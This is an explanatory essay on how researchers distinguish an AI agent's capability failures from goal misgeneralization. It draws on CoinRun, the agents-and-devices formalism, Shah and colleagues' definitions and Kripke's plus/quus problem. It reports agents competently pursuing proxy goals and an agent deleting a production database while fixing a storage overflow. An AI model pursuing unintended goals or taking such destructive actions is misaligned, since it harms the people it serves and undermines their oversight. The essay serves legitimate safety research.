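# Distinguishing a network's mistakes from successful pursuit of a different goal

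## Two descriptions of an agent that misses its target

When a trained AI system does something its designers did not want, it may have failed at the goal they intended or succeeded at some other goal. AI researchers call this a capability failure if the system can no longer act competently in a new setting. They call it goal misgeneralization if the system acts competently there but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. Philosophers of language have argued since the 1980s about a closely related question, namely what makes a person's odd answer an error when it would be right under some other rule.

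### Networks, policies and rewards

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine the network's output for any input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes deep learning as a process in which developers supply examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. During training, a mistake is an output that falls short of a target or score the developers have provided. Once training ends and the network is in use, there may be no such target or score.

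Most of the agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning. The network acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that bring more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. A reward function scores outcomes or actions. Developers use one to train an agent. Theorists also use one to represent a goal they attribute to the agent after training, and this function may differ from the one used in training.

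An out-of-distribution test puts the agent in circumstances that differ systematically from those in training. For example, it might use a building that lacks something all the training buildings had in common. A new building much like the training buildings would not be out of distribution.

### The delivery agent

In an invented example, a company trains an agent to carry parcels through office buildings. The reward is 1 when the parcel reaches the parcel desk and 0 otherwise, which matches exactly what the company wants. The training buildings vary in floor plan and furniture, but the parcel desk is always by the north door, which nobody thought about. After training, the agent delivers nearly every parcel.

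The company then tries the agent in ten new buildings where the desk is somewhere else. In eight of them, the agent steers around the furniture to the north door and stops. In the other two, it gets stuck in a corridor on the way.

One engineer describes the eight trips as failed attempts to reach the desk, which the agent had also been trying to reach throughout training. A second engineer describes them as successful trips to the north door. On this account, the agent had been going to the door all along, and the desk happened to be there during training. The agent succeeded in none of its ten trips if its goal was the desk, and in eight if its goal was the door. The two trips that ended in a corridor are failures on either account, so they don't help decide between the two.

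All ten trips are off-target outputs, meaning outputs or actions that do not achieve what the designers intended, whatever the reason. A mistake is an off-target output that falls short of a standard the system is properly held to. The engineers agree that the eight trips were off-target but disagree about whether they were mistakes.

Real agents have done much the same thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also ran an experiment with a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. They counted it as a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin and carried on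 to the end. By that count, the delivery agent has two capability failures and eight misgeneralized goals. Yet the paper also says of the coin example that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, which sounds more like the first engineer's description.

Other researchers count failures differently. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) studies agents that follow spoken or written directions through a building. Its method would suit the first engineer because it traces each failed route back to the earliest capability error that caused it. A route fails if it misses the assigned destination, so all eight trips would count as failures from the outset, and the open question would be which capability failed first.

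Both descriptions fit the training record perfectly, so the record cannot show which is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that two settings of a network's weights can do equally well on the training data but differ in the test. Which one the developers get depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as its random starting weights. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version for goals. Two objectives, such as "reach the desk" and "reach the north door", can have exactly the same best policies in every training environment, yet in some case outside training the best policies for one do very badly by the other.

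### Three kinds of mistake, and a different goal

The first engineer still has to explain what went wrong. At least three explanations are possible, and some fit the eight trips better than others.

The agent may have had a false belief about its situation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, discuss an agent that takes a roundabout route through a small town. One explanation is that it was heading for a noodle shop without knowing that the shop had closed. The delivery agent could be in a similar position. If desks stood by north doors in every building it ever met, it could carry that assumption into each new building and act sensibly on it. This fits all eight trips. (Talk of "belief" here means only that some state of the network plays the role of information about where things are.)

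The delivery agent may instead have planned badly. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models agents that look only a few steps ahead before they act. In one of its puzzles, the agent uses a key on the first door it meets and can then no longer reach the gem it wanted. The delivery agent might likewise plan its route only as far as a familiar landmark, the north door. But its planning would have to stop at that same landmark in eight different floor plans.

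The third candidate is faulty execution, where the agent's goal, information and plan are sound but its movement goes wrong. Felix (2015), in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, defines slips as errors in performance in which the agent violates her own governing intention. Alanqary and colleagues model them as a small chance, at each step, that the agent takes some other action at random. Random slips fit this case badly. If each building had four doors and slips sent the agent to any of them with equal probability, the chance that all eight trips would end at the north door would be (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. A systematic fault, such as a northward steering bias, would fit better, but that explanation would also have to account for the tidy path around the furniture.

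That leaves false belief as the first engineer's best case, but it is hard to tell apart from a different goal. An example from G. E. M. Anscombe, retold in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and lists what is in the basket. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective corrects the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what the shopper did. Anscombe distinguished mistakes in judgment from mistakes in performance, and Frost (2012) notes that philosophers usually explain her distinction by this difference in "direction of fit".

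Suppose something inside the network amounts to an entry that reads "north door". The entry could work like the detective's list, as a record of where the desk is, and then the eight trips rest on a false belief. It could also work like the shopper's list, as an order about where to end up, which the agent carried out on all eight trips. The agent walks the same route through the building in either case. Its behavior on arrival might differ, because a record should change when there is no desk in sight and an order need not. The agent stopped at the door, which slightly favors the order. This evidence is weak because an agent that never encountered a missing desk in training may have no way of revising the record.

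A wrong goal can also be a mistake if it was supposed to serve a further goal. Alanqary and colleagues include a block-stacking agent that sets out to spell "pear" but for a while builds "paer", a target that is wrong by the standard of the word it set out to spell. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, treats forming goals as a capability that breaks down when the model turns its larger objective into a simpler proxy. If the delivery agent went to the north door in order to reach the desk, the eight trips reached the door but failed at their further goal. So the second engineer has to claim that the door was not a means to the desk, which is a stronger claim than that the agent was going to the door.

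How much an observer allows for mistakes affects which goal they infer. Alanqary and colleagues showed people the puzzle in which the agent wastes its key. Participants recognized that the agent was after a red gem as soon as it opened the first door, though they could see that it would never get there. A standard computer model, which allowed for random slips but not for bad plans, lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow one, the only gem still reachable without a key. It began to treat a failed attempt at one goal as progress toward another. The experimenters knew that the participants were right and the model was wrong because they had constructed the agent's path around a chosen goal. Nobody chose the delivery agent's goal in that way, since the company chose only a reward function and then trained the agent on it.

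### Why the choice matters

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains why the distinction matters in practice, using an agent that plans with two learned parts. One part predicts the outcome of each action, and the other scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions will probably make the agent more competent. But if the scoring part favors the wrong outcomes, better predictions also make the agent better at bringing them about.

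Suppose the company improves the delivery agent's navigation until it never gets stuck. If the second engineer is right, the agent reaches the north door in all ten buildings and still delivers nothing. If the first engineer is right, greater capability corrects the mistake only if it improves the part of the agent that caused it. Better perception could correct a false belief about the desk, but better steering would only take the agent to the wrong place more smoothly.

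Competent pursuit of a wrong goal can also do more damage than incompetence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent trained to visit colored spheres in the right order, which it learned to do by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when they turned its camera image upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skillfully and accumulated negative reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

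A misdelivered parcel does little harm, but the same ambiguity arises when more is at stake. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) considers an AI agent that has permission to fix a storage overflow and deletes a production database. The paper calls this capability misuse if the agent was still trying to free up space, and task drift if it had dropped the fix and taken up data destruction as its objective, although the command is identical in both cases.

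The contrast should not be overstated, because some remedies work whichever engineer is right. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior in the test. A company that moved a few desks around in training might likewise never need to know whether it had corrected a belief or changed a goal. But someone has to notice which feature to vary, and in the example nobody had. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that in real settings a system with a wrong goal may often be incompetent too, and that developers are unlikely to deploy systems whose goals are badly wrong. The evidence from advanced systems is also thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025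 and rated goal misgeneralization "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the strength of the evidence, not how likely goal misgeneralization is.

### Finding out, and what there is to find

The two engineers could still argue about two questions. The evidential question is how to find out which description is true. The company could put the desk in plain view of the entrance, or wall up the north door and see whether the agent goes looking for a desk, and the results would make one description more convincing than the other. The constitutive question is which fact about the agent, its past or its surroundings determines whether the eight trips were failures.

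A result about human preferences shows that even complete knowledge of an agent's policy does not determine its goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split the policy into a reward function, which represents the goal, and a planner, which maps a goal to behavior and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner links the two, because a planner can return the same policy whatever reward function it receives. The delivery agent's walks fit a goal of reaching the door with a competent planner, and a goal of reaching the desk with a planner that mislocates desks. They also fit a goal of avoiding the north door with a planner that reliably picks the worst action.

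Most people would reject the last pair as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not justify rejecting it, since some absurd pairs are among the simplest, and reversing both the goal and the planner of a sensible pair adds very little complexity. They conclude that an observer also needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

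Their theorem concerns only behavior, so something else, such as the agent's training history or the workings of the network, might still determine which pair is right. But more information does not by itself answer the constitutive question, because someone who knew everything about the delivery agent would still have to say which of those facts makes it true that the agent missed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), this is why Saul Kripke's sceptic about meaning grants access to all the relevant facts, though some commentators, including Hannah Ginsborg, dispute that the challenge has nothing to do with knowledge. If no fact about the delivery agent favors the desk over the door as its target, further tests can improve predictions of where it will walk but cannot show that the eight trips were mistakes.

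## How researchers separate capability failures from misgeneralized goals

AI researchers mostly tell capability failures from misgeneralized goals by looking at behavior. The distinction goes back at least to 2018, when Paul Christiano drew it under the names "benign" and "malign" generalization failure, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). Later papers usually cite two definitions, one from Langosco and colleagues and one from Shah and colleagues. The definitions agree on many cases but test competence differently, and both have trouble with an agent that has the right goal and a false belief.

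### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues say a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and behaves in a goal-directed way there. To make "goal-directed" precise, they borrow a comparison from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018). An "agent" is a policy that pursues some reward, and a "device" is one that responds to its observations without pursuing anything. An observer works out which would be more likely to produce the behavior.

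Let τ stand for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. For any reward function R, p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The observer gives each R a prior weight, η_agt(R), before seeing the behavior, and then averages:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The same sum over devices d gives the rival figure:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

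A policy meets the definition when its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its test runs. The observer can then rank the possible goals by multiplying each goal's prior weight by p_agt(τ | R). Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the policy appears to optimize its "behavioral objective". It is an attributed goal, meaning one that an interpreter assigns to the system to explain its behavior.

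They tried the formula on a 20-by-20 grid, where a policy can move up, down, left or right. They built four kinds of trajectory and computed both averages for each. The figures below are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a higher probability.

| Behavior on the grid | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
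| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it happens on a memorized path (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The wandering policy has a 0.0674 probability of being an agent, or odds of about 14 to 1 against. The policy that always finds the goal is also an agent, but it doesn't count as misgeneralizing because its reward is high.

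This checks the formula but shows little about networks, because no network produced these paths. The experimenters knew in advance which paths were directed at a goal. For the misgeneralizing policy, they drew the shortest route to the old goal square, to match what they had seen trained agents do in mazes.

The choice of hypotheses also matters. The possible goals, all weighted equally, were the accessible squares of the grid and the true goal, wherever it was. The only defect an agent could have was making random moves. The list contained no agent that pursues the true goal but is wrong about its location, so a direct walk to the old square could only count as pursuit of that square. Adding such an agent would not help much, because it would still be an agent with low reward and would therefore meet the formal definition of goal misgeneralization, even though it pursues the intended goal.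 The paper's informal definition would exclude it, because that definition requires the policy to appear to optimize a *different* reward.

### The coin and the wall

The paper's trained agents played games from Procgen, a set of simple arcade games with levels generated by a program. In one of these games, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level, and its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

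When the coin was in a new place and the agent ran past it, it isn't clear whether the agent registered the coin. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often that would happen as a baseline. Their agent missed the coin less often than the baseline, which suggests that the coin had some influence. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned nearly the same reward even with the coin made invisible. Failing to recognize the coin in new places would explain that agent's behavior as well as not having it as a goal.

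Moving some of the coins during training improves performance, but it doesn't show which of these descriptions is correct. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. The improved agents were newly trained, so their success shows that such a network can learn to find coins, but not what the original network had learned.

Langosco and colleagues measured the two failure rates on different levels. They counted deaths and stuck agents on levels like those in training, and missed coins on the altered levels. Their capability failure rate therefore does not measure how often moving the coin caused agents to die or get stuck.

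Both "move right" and "go to the tall wall at the end" could explain the agent's runs, so the experimenters tried to determine which goal to attribute to it. The network had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor during training. The experimenters gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

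Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. They concluded that the actor pursues "move right", while the critic favors "move to the wall".

This is good evidence that the wall was not the actor's goal. It also shows that whether the agent succeeded depends on where an observer looks for the goal. All 114 passes were successes if the goal was to move right, but overshoots if the goal is inferred from the critic's estimates. Under the formal definition, the goal is the actor's, because only the actor produces trajectories.

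In the Keys and Chests game, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible, with some visits to chests. But sometimes the agent spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. This was a mistake even if its goal was to collect keys. A single run can therefore contain both a misgeneralized goal and a misperception, and a definition that classifies each policy as only one or the other will miss one of them.

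### Could the system have done what its designers wanted?

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. They start by defining two terms. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the model's instructions or training it a little more on a small amount of data. The model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there without tuning. This second term draws partly on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. A network can meet this second definition without containing a representation of the goal.

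Goal misgeneralization then needs three things in the test setting:

- The model is capable of the intended goal.
- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

They add the capability condition to Langosco and colleagues' definition. If the model could not have pursued the intended goal in the new setting, they call the result a capability failure, even if the model's behavior looks purposeful.

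The two definitions can classify the delivery agent differently. It went to the north door when the parcel desk was elsewhere. Suppose it can recognize a desk only when the desk is beside a door. Under the agents-and-devices definition, its eight trips to the door are goal misgeneralization because they look purposeful but earn no reward. Under the definition by Shah and colleagues, the answer depends on how much more training it needs to reach the desks. If a few extra examples are enough, the agent was already capable and its goal misgeneralized. If it has to learn from scratch what a desk looks like, its capability failed.

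Their main example is the agent that visits colored spheres. When its camera image is upside down, the agent gets stuck, which they class as a capability failure. When it follows the "anti-expert", the partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, they class the behavior as goal misgeneralization and attribute to the agent the goal "follow the partner".

The agent could also have wanted the right order and falsely believed that its partner knew it. This explanation is harder to defend here than for the delivery agent, because this agent observed its past rewards. Each penalty was evidence that the partner was wrong, yet the agent kept following it. That much evidence should have changed the agent's belief. However, the partner was never wrong in training, so the network had no chance to learn what repeated penalties mean when it is following a partner.

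The flipped image raises a different difficulty, because it is not clear that the agent lacked the capability in the paper's sense. A little extra training might well have taught it to handle an upside-down picture, but the paper does not report an attempt. The case does not count as goal misgeneralization because getting stuck serves no goal worth attributing to the agent. So a system that counts as capable can still have a "capability failure".

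The paper's language-model example uses Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt described a computer that evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 after asking for the unknown values. It included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. The model correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it needlessly asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied 6, it gave the right total, 8. Shah and colleagues attribute to the model the goal of asking at least one question before answering. They list asking questions and doing arithmetic as the capabilities it kept.

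This attribution fits the transcripts, but so do others. The model may have misunderstood the expression and treated 6 as an unknown, or it may only have continued a pattern, since the computer's first reply in all ten examples was a question. The model also made an ordinary slip in the same set of transcripts, answering −4 when asked for 6 + *u* with *u* equal to −4. Nobody proposes a goal to explain that answer. The redundant question is easier to attribute to a goal because it was systematic and easy to describe, but systematic mistakes also fit that description.

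A fourth example shows that the attributed goal can be a matter of degree. In a small grid game, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. Shah and colleagues trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples, but it favored shields less strongly than an agent that always preferred them would have. They place its goal between the intended one and a fixed preference for shields. An agent whose only goal was apples but which predicted more monsters might behave in much the same way.

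### What the definitions take for granted

The agents-and-devices comparison needs a prior over goals, and researchers who built on the method concede that a useful prior is generally hard to define. Langosco and colleagues add that the required sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments. They did not compute them for CoinRun, and instead judged by eye that "move right" was a plausible goal.

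An observer's prior over possible goals can change whether they see an agent as failing or as pursuing a different goal. In one maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. An observer whose list of possible goals includes colors will conclude that the agent wants yellow things, while one who lists only shapes will conclude that it keeps failing to reach lines. A long enough list will also contain a reward function that rewards exactly the steps a randomly moving agent took, and if that function had a large prior weight, the observer would conclude that the random agent was pursuing a goal too.

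Shah and colleagues avoid the prior but need a threshold for what counts as tuning "quickly", a question they call "thorny". In a toy example, they stipulate the answer. An assistant learns to book flights for a user named Alice by scoring each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three and stops most of all. In the training data, she twice chooses a non-stop night flight over flights with one stop. The weights (1, −5, 2) predict both choices as well as her true weights do, because the heavy penalty for stops decides them. An assistant with those weights would then book the expensive night flights that Alice likes least.

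Here they simply assume that quick tuning means resetting the three weights. The assistant is then capable of picking the most expensive flight, but not of picking the trip with the fewest daytime flights, since it has no input for that. It is also capable of serving Alice properly, so its goal misgeneralized. The verdict comes easily because the program keeps its goal in three numbers, separate from everything else. A neural network comes with no such label. If a little training sends the delivery agent to the desks, the training may have changed its goal, corrected its belief about where desks are, or taught it to recognize them. Success at the test for capability doesn't show which. (Whether anyone can define capability without first assuming a goal is a problem for the view that mistakes are what disappears under favorable conditions.)

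The description of the task matters as much as the speed. In another example from the paper, an agent that keeps learning as it acts is rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The agent cut down nearly all of them, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave more standing. The paper counts this as goal misgeneralization and lists the retained capability as "chopping trees at a given speed". If the task is to keep a forest productive, the long delay suggests that the agent was not yet able to do it.

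These criteria have no separate category for false beliefs. Suppose an agent wants to reach the desk and wrongly assumes it is by the north door. If a few examples would correct the assumption, the agent meets every criterion for goal misgeneralization, because it acts competently, misses the intended goal, and behaves exactly as if it were pursuing another goal. Langosco and colleagues classify the CoinRun agent as having a misgeneralized goal, but they allow that it may not have recognized the coin, in which case it may have had a false belief of this kind.

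### A faulty map or a faulty score

Ngo and colleagues locate the difference in the two learned parts of their agent's planner. Errors in the transition model, which predicts outcomes, lead to incompetence, while a bias in the reward model, which scores those outcomes, leads to a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues hint at the same division when they say that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward.

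If an agent uses one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them, examining the two models can distinguish a mistake from a different goal. Behavioral tests can't always do this, because two agents could walk the same route to the north door even though their models differ. But an agent also needs to know its current situation. PlaNet, which Ngo and colleagues use to illustrate planning, learns a third model that estimates the current state from past observations and actions. An agent could correctly predict what each step would do and correctly score delivery at the desk, but still plan from a false belief in this third model that the desk is by the door.

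An error in a reward model can be read as either a false prediction or a different goal, because the model learns to predict reward and the planner uses its predictions to choose what to pursue. If the delivery agent's reward model gives a high score to standing at the north door, the planner will treat the door as a goal. The score is also a wrong forecast, because in the new buildings the agent gets no reward at the door. An engineer could therefore say either that the agent is mistaken about where it will get reward or that its goal is to reach the door. The same is true of CoinRun's critic, whose high estimate at the wall is both an incorrect prediction and a proxy goal.

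Many agents lack separate models. The CoinRun agent chose its moves with a policy network, and Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much such "model-free" policies plan toward goals represented in their weights. For these agents, the contrast between map and score is a way of thinking about the failure until someone can find the corresponding parts in the network.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, reports that capability failures and misgeneralized goals are often hard to tell apart in practice. Her example is a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. She points out that a system that has learned this rule competently will fail to predict malignancy on more varied images. Shah and colleagues use the same classifier as a possible case of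 goal misgeneralization, with "detect rulers" as the goal, though most doctors would just say that it gets diagnoses wrong.

Hadshar also interviewed six AI researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the paper by Shah and colleagues. Krakovna said of the published examples, "We call it goal misgeneralization maybe more as a shorthand". She explained that the behavior can generalize in several coherent ways, but that nobody can say the system has learned a goal, and that it may just be following a wrong heuristic. Hadshar thinks the examples conclusively show only "behavioral" goal misgeneralization. She also considers the reply that this may be enough, since a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever happens inside it. That is a fair point about danger, but it doesn't settle whether the system made a mistake.

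### How papers of 2025 and 2026 use the terms

Recent surveys mostly repeat the conclusion that an agent learned a different goal, without the tests used to support it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as an AI learning a goal that appears correct in training but turns out to be wrong in use, and states that the CoinRun agent "in fact learns" to go to the end of the level. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agents built on language models, likewise describes a policy that pursues a different objective at deployment. Neither description explicitly requires the agent to be competent.

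Some developers train with process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. The same review, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, reports that these help with steps a checker can assess one at a time, mainly in mathematics, but finds no evidence that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. This makes sense if the objective is wrong, because each step toward the north door may still be sound.

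*Institutional AI* (2026) goes further, calling such studies "the most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence" and presenting the agents-and-devices framework as their formal basis. That overstates the support, since the only calculation in the original agents-and-devices paper concerns paths that the experimenters drew themselves.

Other publications describe the same coin experiment in terms of mistakes. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines goal misgeneralization as drawing "general but incorrect lessons" from training, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nearly the same wording. An agent that has drawn an incorrect lesson has made a mistake, but it may still be trying to do what its designers wanted. The 2025 edition also found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems, as opposed to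 narrow ones.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that the examples of goal misgeneralization carry over to better systems, because many of them depend on very simple agents and any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. Its author asked GPT-4o to suppose that its goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the model gave moral reasons for not pursuing that goal at all costs. The point about simple agents is reasonable, but the argument from explanation is weaker because, under Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization requires that the system could have pursued the intended goal. They imagine a scheduling assistant that knows Alice would prefer a video call but books a restaurant anyway. A model's ability to explain the right goal shows that it has relevant knowledge, but tests on language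 models are needed to find out what it does with that knowledge.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues amend the definitions by treating both the true goal and the proxy as reward functions. They call a training situation "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as in a building whose desk stands by the north door, and "distinguishing" otherwise. They prove that if distinguishing situations are rare enough, training for the highest average reward can allow a policy that follows the proxy.

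Suppose an agent earns 1 for each delivery to a desk, and the desk is by the door in all but one of 200 buildings. Suppose also that training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. An agent that always goes to the door loses at most 0.005 on average, so training can stop there. One proposed remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that picks the situations where its policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. The adversary would soon pick buildings where the desk is not by the door. In grid-world experiments, current methods of this type resisted goal misgeneralization better than standard training did, though not always.

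They carefully say that the policy behaves "as if" it pursued the proxy. The theorem also avoids the dispute between the two engineers. In its main version, the policy observes the whole situation, so there is no hidden desk for it to be wrong about, and the bad policy is defined as one that is optimal for the proxy, so its competence is assumed.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) examines false beliefs in agents that plan by generating target states to aim for. The thesis finds that most of these agents trust the targets they generate even when no route leads there. Zhao calls this behavior "delusional" and adds a component that estimates whether a target is feasible, so the agent can reject impossible ones. Performance improved significantly in several kinds of agent. The component changes the agent's beliefs about what is possible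 without changing the reward it is trying to earn, so the improvement is what one would expect if the original fault was a mistake rather than pursuit of a different goal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* goes furthest in formalizing belief. It uses causal influence diagrams, which chart how facts in an environment affect one another, what an agent observes and what it gains. The framework represents both the agent's subjective picture of the world and the environment it was trained in. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, but the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". An agent that keeps answering "no wind" might wrongly believe that the gauge works, or its goal might be to report whatever the gauge shows. In a diagram, the first design error is a false model of the weather station and the second is a different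 utility.

The framework's clarity depends on strong idealizations. An agent counts as "robustly capable" only if its policy is the best possible under every change in the environment. The delivery agent got stuck in two of ten buildings, so it is not robustly capable of reaching the door or the desk. The framework also cannot represent bad planning, because the paper assumes that agents make optimal use of their models of the world. Finally, the theorist writes the agent's utility and beliefs into the diagram from the start. With a trained network, researchers would still have to explain what makes one internal state a belief about the desk and another a goal.

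## The error and normativity objections

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means one thing by a word and not another. He found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings and presented it without endorsing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*. It mainly targets the idea that a person's actual and possible behavior settles what she means, and therefore which of her answers are wrong. The same idea is tempting for a trained network because engineers can examine its behavior as thoroughly as they like.

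### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because she has always used "+" for a function called quus and not for plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition, with ⊕ for quus:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

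x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit both functions. The sceptic admits that the suggestion is wild, but asks which fact about her makes it false. She might reply that she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. But she has only ever counted heaps up to a certain size, so the sceptic can give "count" an equally odd meaning. He can reinterpret any rule she uses to explain "count" in the same way.

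The dispute is over whether her answer has to match addition, which gives 125 for 68 and 57, or quus, which gives 5.

One natural reply appeals to her dispositions, meaning what she would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever occur. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Likewise, the woman would still have had the disposition to answer 125 if nobody had asked her. On the simplest dispositional theory, she means addition by "+" because she would answer any such question with the sum. Kripke raised three objections to this theory, which philosophers call the error, finitude and normativity problems.

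### The error problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the error problem with a speaker called Smith, who always forgets to carry. For 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down the 8 and forgets the 1. Then she adds 1 and 1 and answers 28. Most people would say that Smith means addition and is bad at it. But on the simple theory, she means whatever function her answers follow. That function gives 28 for 19 + 19, so her answer is right.

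The problem also arises outside arithmetic. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) imagines someone who applies the word "horse" to horses but would also apply it to a horsey-looking cow on a dark enough night. On the theory that a word means whatever its speaker would apply it to, her word means "horse or cow", and she is right about the cow. Boghossian objects both that the theory assigns the word the wrong meaning and that it makes error impossible by definition, since anything she is disposed to say comes out correct.

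Appealing to other speakers doesn't solve the problem. One proposal is that a person uses a word correctly if her community would use it the same way. Boghossian replies that if one person can mistake a cow for a horse in bad light, so can 17,000 people with similar eyes. Many mistakes are systematic in this way, so a whole community can share them, and so can a group of networks. If engineers trained ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights, all ten might drop the carry when adding 19 and 19 and output 28, which would be wrong even though their outputs matched.

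### The carry-less adder

Suppose developers want a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99, but they accidentally train it only on pairs such as 42 and 37, where neither column of digits adds up to more than 9. The network learns to add each column separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. It gets every training example right but drops the carry whenever a pair requires one.

A single column has 100 possible pairs of digits, and 55 of them add up to 9 or less. With two columns, the network's answer therefore matches the sum for 55 × 55, or 3,025, of the 10,000 possible pairs of numbers. For the other 6,975, its answer is too small by 10, 100 or 110.

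| Columns whose digits add up to 10 or more | Number of pairs | Example | Network's answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3,025 | 42 and 37 | 79 | 79 |
| Units only | 2,475 | 19 and 19 | 28 | 38 |
| Tens only | 2,475 | 50 and 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 2,025 | 99 and 99 | 88 | 198 |

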